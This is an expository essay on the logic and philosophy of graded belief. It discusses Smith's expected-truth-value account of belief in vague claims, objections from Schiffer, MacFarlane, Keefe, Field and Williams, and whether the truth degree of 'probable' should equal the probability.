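Berta may not have a probability for each of Emil's possible heights. Suppose that Clara described him on another bad line. With probability 0.5 she said that he was 185 cm tall, with probability 0.3 that he was 175 or 185 cm tall, and with probability 0.2 Berta understood nothing, which leaves every height possible. Each case gives a set of possible heights, whose mass is the probability of that case. For a two-valued event, Berta's belief would be the total mass of the sets in which the event is certain. Flaminio, Godo and Marchioni, in *Logics for belief functions on MV-algebras*, describe Kroupa's extension to vague events, which averages the lowest truth degree in each set, weighted by mass. "Emil is tall" again gets 0.5 · 1 + 0.3 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.65. But "Emil is not tall" gets 0 instead of 0.35, because all three sets contain 185 cm, a height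 at which it is completely false.

Evidence can also be vague. If Clara only said "He's tall", her words fit 185 cm completely, 175 cm half and 165 cm not at all. Flaminio, Godo and Marchioni take the degree to which evidence supports a proposition to be the lowest value of the Łukasiewicz implication from the evidence to the proposition across all possibilities. Clara's words support "Emil is tall" to degree 1, but t ⊙ t only to degree 0.5, since at 175 cm the implication is 0.5 → 0 = 0.5. A description that fits 175 cm to degree 0.5 and no other height would support a contradiction to degree 0.5. Flaminio and colleagues therefore also treat the case where every piece of evidence fits at least one possibility completely. As with ordinary belief functions, the degree of belief is the truth degree of P□φ, and different axioms for □ correspond to two-valued evidence, vague evidence, and vague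 evidence that fits at least one possibility completely.

### A half-true claim and a fair coin

This mathematics does not show that people should believe vague propositions to the degree of their expected truth value. For Smith, one should believe to degree 0.5 both that a man known for certain to be 175 cm tall is tall and that a fair coin will land heads. Schiffer (2003) thinks that these are two different attitudes, and that standard partial belief should obey the laws of probability while vagueness-related partial belief should not. He defines a borderline case as one to which people in an ideal position to judge can rationally respond with vagueness-related partial belief. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-Related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, grants that vagueness and a kind of partial belief are connected, though partial belief in general is not specific to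 vagueness.

MacFarlane's *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe* compares two cases. If two fair coins are about to be tossed, one should believe to degree 0.25 that the first will land heads and the second tails. Suppose instead that one has inspected the coins and believes to degree 0.5 that the first is shiny and to degree 0.5 that the second is old, because each is a borderline case. Believing to degree 0.25 that the first is shiny and the second is old seems wrong, and 0.5 seems reasonable.

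This is good evidence that the two halves combine differently, but it isn't evidence against Smith. His formula gives 0.25 for the tosses, where the conjunction is true in one of four equally probable worlds. It gives 0.5 for "shiny and old", where there is only one world and each conjunct is true to degree 0.5, so the minimum is 0.5. One kind of belief is enough for both cases, as long as belief in a conjunction depends on the worlds and not just on the beliefs in its parts.

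Schiffer's own rules for mixed cases run into trouble here. Every proposition gets a standard and a vagueness-related belief, and the four numbers for a proposition and its negation must add up to 1. In an example of MacFarlane's, John thinks that Frank has 0, 18, 37 or 5,000 hairs with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and would believe "Frank is bald" to degrees 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0 if he knew which. John's doubts about Mary's height are similar. "Mary is tall" gets 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0 with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. To find John's beliefs in "Frank is bald and Mary is tall", Schiffer multiplies the standard beliefs in the two parts and takes the smaller of the vagueness-related ones. The numbers then no longer add up to 1:

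| John's belief | Schiffer's rules | Average over worlds |
|---|---|---|
| standard, in the conjunction | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| standard, in its negation | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| vagueness-related, in the conjunction | 0.26 | 0.307 |
| vagueness-related, in its negation | 0.21 | 0.193 |
| total | 0.97 | 1 |

The last column uses Smith's formula and treats John's doubts about Frank and Mary as independent. The standard belief is the probability that the conjunction is wholly true, and the vagueness-related belief is the amount that worlds where it is partly true add to its expected truth value. The two columns differ because the minimum of two averages isn't the average of the minimums. So Smith's theory can keep Schiffer's distinction by dividing one number into two parts, and the distinction works better there.

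Schiffer would not accept this rescue, because he rejects truth degrees. He argues that if "Harry is bald" were true to degree 0.5, it would be definitely wrong to say that it is true that Harry is bald, yet people are somewhat tempted to say it. MacFarlane replies that "It is true that Harry is bald" should also have degree 0.5. Otherwise "Harry is bald if and only if it is true that Harry is bald" would not be wholly true in Łukasiewicz logic. "It is false that Harry is bald" also gets 0.5, which fits people's feeling that they could say either.

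### The same number, different decisions

*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* raises an objection to Smith that is harder to answer. It argues that two rational people can have the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief and still decide differently. Suppose, for example, that two directors each need an actor who will look tall beside the leading lady. One knows the only candidate is 175 cm tall. The other thinks the only candidate is equally likely to be 185 or 165 cm tall. Both believe "The candidate is tall" to degree 0.5. The second director may well invite the candidate to audition while the first does not.

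Smith can say that the directors want someone who is *clearly* tall, and that their degrees of belief in this are 0 and 0.5. He treats a similar case, of somebody who wants a very tall person, in the same way. Keefe doubts that such redescriptions always work. Someone who wants coffee may have no inclination to drink a mixture of coffee and tea, and this may be a wish for something that is definitely coffee. But someone else may accept mixtures that are nearly coffee and lose interest quickly as the share of tea rises. This person's inclination matches neither the degree of "It is coffee" nor that of "It is definitely coffee". Keefe also points out that if a person's wish is "the taller the better", as in Smith's example of choosing a basketball player, beliefs about heights explain the choice without the word "tall".

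Smith's main argument for measuring belief with a single number is that a degree of belief is the strength of a tendency to act. One can't tend both strongly and weakly to act as if the dog Fido is dangerous, because one can't back away slowly and run off screaming at the same time. Keefe replies that doing one thing at a time doesn't show that the tendency behind it has a single strength. She adds that Smith himself thinks it irrational to bet on a proposition unless one is sure that no vagueness affects it, since nobody could settle the bet. Someone who believes a half-true claim to degree 0.5 should therefore refuse good odds that they should accept on a coin landing heads, which they also believe to degree 0.5.

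Smith answers that this concerns ordinary bets, whereas the argument about sure losses uses bets that can pay out partially. Keefe calls these unworkable. One could make them workable by agreeing on a scale in advance, such as 165 to 185 cm, but then the bet would be on Emil's height, and the meaning of "tall" would no longer matter.

A graph can distinguish states of belief that a single number cannot. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, mentions that MacFarlane argued in 2010 for representing people's states of belief by graphs instead of single numbers. One such graph shows, for each degree d, how probable a person finds it that the proposition is true to at least degree d. For the proposition that a fair coin will land heads, the graph is a level line at 0.5. For a claim that is certainly half true, it stays at 1 up to d = 0.5 and then drops to 0. For Berta's belief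 about Emil, it is 0.8 up to d = 0.5 and 0.5 from there on. The area under the graph is the expected truth value, which is 0.5 in the first two cases and 0.65 in the third. If decisions depend on the graph's shape as well as its area, Smith's number sometimes leaves out information that matters to them.

### Beliefs that add up to less than 1

In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Hartry Field starts from a different intuition. If we know everything about Joe's income, assets and debts and he is still a borderline case of "rich", it is misguided to speculate about whether he is rich. Field contrasts this with questions that have an answer nobody can find out, for instance about the inside of a black hole. Field thinks that someone who sees no answer to speculate about can have a very low degree of belief in both "Joe is rich" and "Joe is not rich". These two degrees of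 belief then add up to less than 1, even though the degree of belief in "Joe is rich or Joe is not rich" is 1.

One way to get such beliefs is to let the degree of belief in φ be the probability that φ is determinately the case. Berta would then believe "Emil is tall" to degree 0.5, "Emil is not tall" to degree 0.2, and the disjunction to degree 1. These degrees have the form P□φ, with □ read as "determinately", so they form a belief function, as her beliefs about the weather at the hut do. Here, though, the question is open because of what "tall" means, not because of Berta's evidence.

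Williams explains where Field and Smith part. The numbers 1 and 0 can stand for truth and falsity in the formula for probability because they are the degrees of belief that an omniscient person would have in true and false propositions. Truth degrees need a similar interpretation, which Williams calls their *cognitive loading*. What would somebody who knew everything believe about a half-true claim? Berta's degrees of belief depend on the answer:

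| Omniscient belief in a half-true claim | Emil is tall | Emil is not tall | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The second row is Smith's answer. The first agrees with Field about the two simple claims, but not about "Emil is tall or Emil is not tall", which Field wants to keep at 1. The truth tables don't determine which row to adopt. In *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of Smith's book, Williams (2011) suggests another possibility, that the ideal response to a claim with truth degree k is to be disposed to affirm it a fraction k of the time and deny it the rest of the time.

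Smith's theory has a clear advantage over Field's in explaining why people asked to pick a tall man will choose Anton over Boris. A belief of 0.7 in "Anton is tall" and 0.6 in "Boris is tall" would account for this. If both men are known to be borderline cases, Field's theory assigns both claims a belief of 0, so it can't explain the choice by a difference in belief. But Field's theory better explains why nobody tries to find out more about whether Anton is tall, while everybody wants to lift the cup and look at the coin.

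### Half-believing a contradiction

If Emil is certainly 175 cm tall, Smith's theory recommends believing both "Emil is tall and not tall" and "Emil is tall or not tall" to degree 0.5. Smith also wants to keep classical logic. He defines ψ as following from φ if ψ has at least degree 0.5 whenever φ has more than 0.5. The disjunction never falls below 0.5 and the contradiction never rises above it, so the disjunction counts as a logical truth and everything follows from the contradiction.

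Williams objects that logic then no longer guides belief in the usual way, which is that people should believe logical truths fully and contradictions not at all. He shows that a different logic can play this role, one in which ψ follows from φ if ψ is never less true than φ. This holds exactly when φ → ψ is valid in Łukasiewicz logic. The expected truth values are then the functions b that give 1 to logical truths and 0 to contradictions, never decrease from a premise to its conclusion, and satisfy b(φ ∧ ψ) + b(φ ∨ ψ) = b(φ) + b(ψ). But "tall or not tall" is not a logical truth in this logic, so Smith has to choose between classical logic and a logic that fits his account of belief.

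Williams also finds it implausible that some contradictions deserve an intermediate degree of belief. A defender of Łukasiewicz logic can point out that t ⊙ ¬t is always wholly false and t ⊕ ¬t always wholly true. But strong conjunction gives the wrong result for "shiny and old", which it assigns degree 0.

Williams would rather measure the truth degree of "tall" by the share of acceptable sharp limits that a man reaches. If the limits spread evenly from 165 to 185 cm, "Anton is tall" still gets 0.7, but "Anton is tall and not tall" gets 0, because no limit makes it true. Averaging over heights and limits gives an ordinary probability. MacFarlane's case of Tim and Tek, adapted from Keefe, favours this proposal. Tek is taller than Tim. "Tek is tall" has degree 0.5 and "Tim is tall" has degree 0.4. Since "Tek is not tall" also has degree 0.5, any truth-functional "and" makes "Tim is tall and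 Tek is not" as true as "Tim and Tek are both tall". Yet no limit makes the first sentence true, because Tek reaches every limit that Tim does.

| | Weak conjunction | Strong conjunction | Share of sharp limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tek is tall and not tall | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tim is tall and Tek is not | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tim and Tek are both tall | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Coin A is shiny and coin B is old | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

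The 0.25 assumes that the limits for "shiny" and "old" are independent. The shares do best on the first three sentences, where the parts are connected, and weak conjunction does best on the last, so no column fits all the intuitions.

### Two people who know the same height

Keefe's most direct objection concerns people who disagree about a word. Bob and Cam both know exactly how tall Tek is, but Bob uses "tall" more generously, so it is natural to say that he believes "Tek is tall" more strongly. On Smith's theory their degrees of belief must be the same, because only one world is possible for both of them and the truth degree in it doesn't depend on opinion. Keefe notes that ordinary subjective probability doesn't have this problem. Truth values are objective there too, but people can assign different probabilities to the possible worlds. Bob and Cam have only one world to consider, so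 on Smith's theory nothing subjective remains that could make their beliefs differ.

Smith could reply that his formula describes the beliefs people ought to have, so at least one of the two is mistaken. This is hard to accept for "tall", because the end points of its scale are a choice. A better reply would let worlds differ in what "tall" means as well as in how tall people are. Bob would give more weight to scales that start low. His beliefs would still be averages of truth degrees and form a state, so the theorems of Mundici, Kroupa and Panti would still apply. But the averages would no longer be based on one correct truth degree for "Tek is tall", and Smith's theory would lose its tie between belief and the facts about vague words.

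Keefe thinks one shouldn't expect any theory of vagueness to tell people what to believe about borderline cases. Asked whether Tek is tall, people may say that they don't know, that he neither is nor isn't, or that he is "tallish", and no exact number need correspond to any of these answers. She imagines someone who wants a red ball and a big rabbit equally, and who must choose between a borderline red ball and a borderline big rabbit. The person would pick one, but the choice might well be arbitrary and show nothing about which belief is stronger. For a single word such as "tall", comparisons are much easier, and a scale from 0 to 1 describes them fairly well.

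## Is it right to equate the truth degree of “probable” with the probability?

"Tall" needs a scale whose end points somebody has to choose. The logic of belief claims seems to avoid this choice for "probable", because the truth degree of "Rain is probable" is simply the probability of rain. The argument for this has three premises:

- "Probable" is a graded word, since one thing can be more probable than another.
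- A sentence with a graded word can be true to a degree.
- The truth degree of "φ is probable" is the probability of φ.

Flaminio and colleagues support equating the truth degree with the probability by pointing out that "φ is plausible" becomes truer as our confidence in φ grows. But this would also hold if the truth degree were the square of the probability. Baldi and colleagues describe the approach as taking sentences like "φ is probable" at face value, which raises the question of how people use the word "probable".

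### More likely, very likely

Hardly anyone disputes that "probable" and "likely" are graded. Klecha, in *Positive and Conditional Semantics for Gradable Modals*, found that 18% of the uses of "likely" in a large collection of texts were comparative, compared with an average of 9% for gradable adjectives and 0.15% for adjectives like "dead".

The linguist Daniel Lassiter argues in *Modality, Scale Structure, and Scalar Reasoning* that "more likely" works like "heavier" rather than "hotter". The weights of two stones add up when you put them together, but two hot stones together aren't hotter than the hotter one. The likelihoods of mutually exclusive events also add up, so Lassiter analyses likelihood as probability.

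The negation axiom, P¬φ ↔ ¬Pφ, suits "likely" but not "certain". Klecha observes that if a candidate's victory couldn't be less likely, defeat couldn't be more likely, whereas if victory couldn't be less *certain*, defeat couldn't be less certain either. Necessity measures fit "certain" better because they can give 0 to both φ and ¬φ.

### A word with a threshold

Graded words don't have to produce truth degrees. Anton's 179 cm is a degree of height, not of truth. Santorio and Romoli (2017), in *Probability and implicatures*, assume that "Anton is tall" contains an unspoken element that takes a standard of height from the context. The sentence is true if Anton exceeds the standard and false otherwise. "Likely" works the same way, with probability in place of height. Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, uses a fixed threshold, so that "Probably φ" is true if the probability of φ is greater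 than ½.

Even in "70% likely", the percentage needn't be a degree of truth. Klecha compares it to a measurement, like the "179 cm" in "179 cm tall", because people who accept "70% likely" still find "half likely" odd, though "half full" is fine.

Suppose rain has probability 0.2 and somebody says it will probably rain. Most listeners would call this false, not one-fifth true. A defender of truth degrees can reply that "Emil is tall" also sounds false if Emil is 169 cm and the sentence has degree 0.2. But the scale for "tall" gives 0 to everyone below 165 cm, while "φ is probable" has degree 0 only if φ has probability 0. So in a lottery with 100 tickets, "This ticket will probably win" has degree 0.01, although no speaker would consider it even slightly true.

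People's willingness to call an event probable also depends on how many alternatives they have in mind, according to experiments cited in *Talking about probability* (2015). A horse with a 0.4 chance may seem a probable winner against six rivals with 0.1 each, but hardly against a single rival with 0.6. Equating the truth degree of Pφ with the probability of φ gives 0.4 in both races.

Thresholds are easy to express with Δ and truth constants. The table includes Lassiter's conditions for three adjectives, as Klecha reports them, with 0.6 as the standard for "likely".

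| Word | True if the probability is | Formula | Value at 0.7 | Value at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| possible | above 0 | ¬Δ¬Pr | 1 | 1 |
| probably (Yalcin) | above ½ | ¬Δ(Pr → 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| likely | at least 0.6 | Δ(0.6 → Pr) | 1 | 0 |
| certain | 1 | ΔPr | 0 | 0 |
| Pr by itself | – | Pr | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Someone who accepts the threshold account of English can therefore still use the logic, reading Pr as a measure of how probable rain is and one of the other formulas as the sentence "Rain is probable".

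The context rarely settles the threshold exactly, though, so "probable" could still have truth degrees. As with "tall", the truth degree of "Rain is probable" could be the share of acceptable thresholds that the probability of rain reaches. This share would equal the probability if every threshold from 0 to 1 were equally acceptable, but nobody would accept a threshold of 0.05. If the acceptable thresholds spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.9, "Rain is probable" has degree 0.6 when rain has probability 0.7, degree 0 at 0.4 or below, and degree 1 at 0.9 or above. This scale differs from the one the logic uses, where the truth degree is the probability.

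### Why the axioms allow only one scale

Let g be a function from probabilities to truth degrees, so that Pφ has the degree g(μ(φ)). The scale from 0.4 to 0.9 gives one such function. Which functions make the axioms for P wholly true for every probability μ?

The tautology axioms require g(1) = 1, and the negation axiom requires g(1 − x) = 1 − g(x). It follows that g(0) = 0 and g(½) = ½. The scale from 0.4 to 0.9 fails already, because it gives ½ the degree 0.2. For events that exclude each other and have probabilities x and y, the additivity axiom requires

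g(x + y) = min(1, g(x) + g(y)).

Additivity and g(1) = 1 are not enough to determine g, because the sum stops at 1. The function g(x) = min(1, 2x) meets both conditions. It makes heads and tails both wholly probable for a fair coin, and the negation axiom excludes it for this reason. The two axioms together leave only one function:

- By additivity, g(x + y) is either 1 or g(x) + g(y), so it is at least g(x). This means that g never goes down.
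- If x + y is at most 1, then y is at most 1 − x, and so g(y) ≤ g(1 − x) = 1 − g(x). Therefore g(x) + g(y) is at most 1, the cap makes no difference, and g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y).
- Now take n equally probable events, exactly one of which must occur. Their degrees add up to g(1) = 1, so g(1/n) = 1/n. For m of these events together, g(m/n) = m/n.
- Any other number x lies between fractions that are as close to it as one likes. Since g never goes down, g(x) = x. ∎

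The proof assumes that the same g applies to everybody. For Berta alone, the axioms allow another scale. If the truth degrees came from the weights 0.5, 0.22, 0.06 and 0.22 instead of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, Pr would have degree 0.72 and Pw 0.56. All the axioms would still hold, and all events would keep their order. But this scale can't be right for someone who thinks five worlds equally probable, because it turns 0.2 into 0.22 and the five degrees would add up to 1.1. Requiring a common scale is reasonable, since "probable" should mean the same whoever uses it.

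The result also depends on the Łukasiewicz connectives. One could square all the truth degrees and change "not" to (1 − √x)² and ⊕ to min(1, √x + √y)². Berta's degrees for rain and no rain would then be 0.49 and 0.09, and the new "not" would turn one into the other. Formulas without truth constants would be wholly true in the same cases as before. One therefore has to choose the scale and the connectives together, and Łukasiewicz's connectives have the advantage of being based on ordinary addition.

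Hájek and colleagues wrote that, given a probability, "we are free to define" the truth degree of "φ is probable" as the probability of φ. It seems right to treat this as a definition. It makes the laws of probability easy to state in Łukasiewicz logic, but it doesn't describe what English speakers mean by "probable". English does agree with the negation axiom to some extent. Santorio and Romoli note that people typically take "It's not likely that we will hire Mary" to mean that it's likely that we won't.

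### Are the truth degrees idle?

Without grades, an inference treats its premises as wholly true, which is awkward for plain belief claims. If we write a forecaster's claim that rain is probable as the premise Pr, we can infer that there is no chance of a dry day, because Pr has the value 1 only if rain has probability 1.

To record a realistic forecast, we need a premise such as 0.7 → Pr. The earlier graded proof about rain and wind then takes this form:

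| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 → Pr | premise |
| 2 | 0.6 → Pw | premise |
| 3 | Pr → (Pw → P(r ∧ w)) | provable from the axioms for P |
| 4 | (0.7 ⊙ 0.6) → P(r ∧ w) | steps 1 to 3 |
| 5 | 0.3 → P(r ∧ w) | step 4, since 0.7 ⊙ 0.6 = 0.3 |

Every line is wholly true if the premises are, and nobody has to assert anything true only to degree 0.7. A critic can conclude that 0.7 is merely a quantity, like the μ(r) in the inequality 10μ(r) ≥ 7, and that calling it a truth degree adds nothing. The translations into two-valued logic support this conclusion because they preserve all such inferences.

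One reply is that people also evaluate statements without drawing inferences from them, and the 0.9 for "Rain is not much more probable than wind" measures how well this statement fits Berta's beliefs. This is better than replying that we need the value of Pr to check whether 0.7 → Pr is true, because we need the value of μ(r) to check the inequality too.

### Is the degree in the belief or in what one believes?

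Bayesians, who model rational belief by probabilities, usually take Berta's 0.7 to be the strength of her belief that it rained. In *Belief about Probability*, Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) hold instead that she believes, without any degree, that there is a 70% chance that it rained. By "chance" they mean evidential probability, which is how strongly a body of evidence supports a proposition.

They point out that this is how people talk. We say "Willem thinks there's a 90% chance of rain", whereas they regard phrases like "90% confident" as invented and not part of ordinary language. They also argue that someone who says rain is very likely doesn't assert anything more strongly than someone who says it is unlikely. The likelihood must therefore be part of what the speaker asserts, and if we believe the speaker, it must be part of what we believe.

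Their view also explains simply why some combinations of beliefs are irrational. Suppose someone thinks rain is more probable than "rain or snow". If this is a belief about chances, it can't be true. On the usual view, the person believes "rain" more strongly than "rain or snow", and the two propositions are compatible, so Bayesians need a further argument, often from decision theory, to show what is wrong.

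The logic of belief claims treats such cases as Buchanan and Dogramaci would like. "Rain is more probable than rain or snow" becomes ¬Δ(Pr → P(r ∨ s)), which is wholly false for every probability. But Pr doesn't contain a number. Their version of Berta's belief is Δ(Pr ↔ 0.7), which is either true or false, while Pr has 0.7 as its truth degree:

| View | What Berta believes | Role of the 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
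| usual Bayesian view | r | strength of the belief |
| Buchanan and Dogramaci | Δ(Pr ↔ 0.7) | part of what she believes |
| Hájek and colleagues | r | truth degree of the further statement Pr |

Sarah Moss holds a view close to Buchanan and Dogramaci's. As MacFarlane describes it, the content of "It is likely to snow" is the set of probability distributions that give snow a high probability. Pφ is a graded version of such a content, because a distribution fits it to a degree equal to the probability the distribution gives φ. As a content, Pφ is something one can believe, deny or combine with other statements, rather than an attitude.

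The logic leaves open whose probability μ is. If it is Berta's own degree of belief, Pr seems to be a statement about Berta. Yalcin warns against reading ordinary speech this way. If Cleopatra says that Antony's fleet probably outnumbers the enemy's, she expresses her confidence, but her statement is about the fleets.

Disagreements cause a similar problem. If Berta says that rain has probability 0.7 and Clara says 0.2, they seem to contradict each other, but they don't if each is describing her own beliefs or evidence. Buchanan and Dogramaci answer that everyone should judge both claims by their own current evidence, so that at most one can be true. A single modality P fits this answer, because no probability of rain makes both claims wholly true. With separate modalities P_B and P_C, both can be true, which is right for reports of what Berta and Clara believe.

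Yalcin also observed that it makes no sense to suppose that it isn't raining and is probably raining. He explains this by saying that "probably" describes a body of information and not the world. Anyone who accepts that it isn't raining has information that gives rain probability 0, so they can't also accept that it is probably raining. In the model of Berta's beliefs, however, r is false in the world "neither" while Pr has degree 0.7, which is possible because Berta's information may be misleading.

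An old objection to views like Buchanan and Dogramaci's is that someone can be fairly confident that it will rain without having the concept of probability. They reply that a belief can depend on something without being about it. A child who believes that it is noon needn't have heard of time zones, and Berta needn't think about evidence. But they accept that she must have a concept of chance. Animals and small children also seem to expect things more or less strongly, and it is hard to believe that they have this concept. The logic doesn't require them to have it, because an observer can use Pφ to describe a believer who couldn't understand the formula.

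### How strongly should one believe that rain is probable?

If a degree of belief is an expected truth value, Berta can also have a degree of belief in Pr, "Rain is probable". Suppose she is certain that her probability for rain is 0.7. Pr then has degree 0.7 in every world she considers possible, so its expected truth value is also 0.7, and she should believe "Rain is probable" as strongly as "It rained". The same holds for every event φ, including compound ones, but not for compounds of belief claims. For example, she should believe Pr ∧ P¬r to degree 0.3, but r ∧ ¬r to degree 0.

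It may seem strange that she believes Pr to degree 0.7, since she has no doubt about the probability. But her belief resembles that of people who know Anton's height and believe "Anton is tall" to degree 0.7. She should believe Δ(Pr ↔ 0.7), "The probability of rain is 0.7", to degree 1, in agreement with Buchanan and Dogramaci.

If "probable" refers to an objective probability that she doesn't know, the two degrees of belief still agree. This follows from the Principal Principle, a rule due to the philosopher David Lewis. It requires someone who knows only that an event has the objective probability n to believe in the event to degree n. Suppose a coin lands heads with objective probability 0.9 or 0.5, and Berta thinks both equally likely. Her degree of belief in heads should be

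0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.7,

and the same sum is the expected truth degree of "Heads is probable".

Buchanan and Dogramaci describe a more extreme case. A fair coin toss decides whether the next toss will use a two-headed or a two-tailed coin. After the first toss, the objective probability of heads on the second is 1 or 0, but anyone who hasn't seen the result should believe in heads to degree 0.5. The last column of the table uses Yalcin's threshold of ½.

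| Objective probability of heads | Belief in heads | Belief in "Heads is probable", by degrees | Belief in "Heads is probable", by threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| known to be 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| known to be 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 1 or 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first two rows, the threshold account is closer to what people would say. Somebody who knows that a coin lands heads seven times out of ten has no doubt that heads is probable.

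Belief in φ and belief in Pφ can differ when P expresses the probability assigned by someone who knows less than the believer. If Clara has read the weather station's records, she is certain that it rained, but she needn't be certain that Berta finds rain probable.

Even where the two degrees of belief agree, bets on the two statements differ. Suppose Berta knows that the objective probability of heads is 0.7 and pays 0.70 euros for a bet on heads. She will get back one euro or nothing. If she pays the same price for a bet on "Heads is probable" that pays the statement's truth degree in euros, she will get back exactly 0.70 euros.
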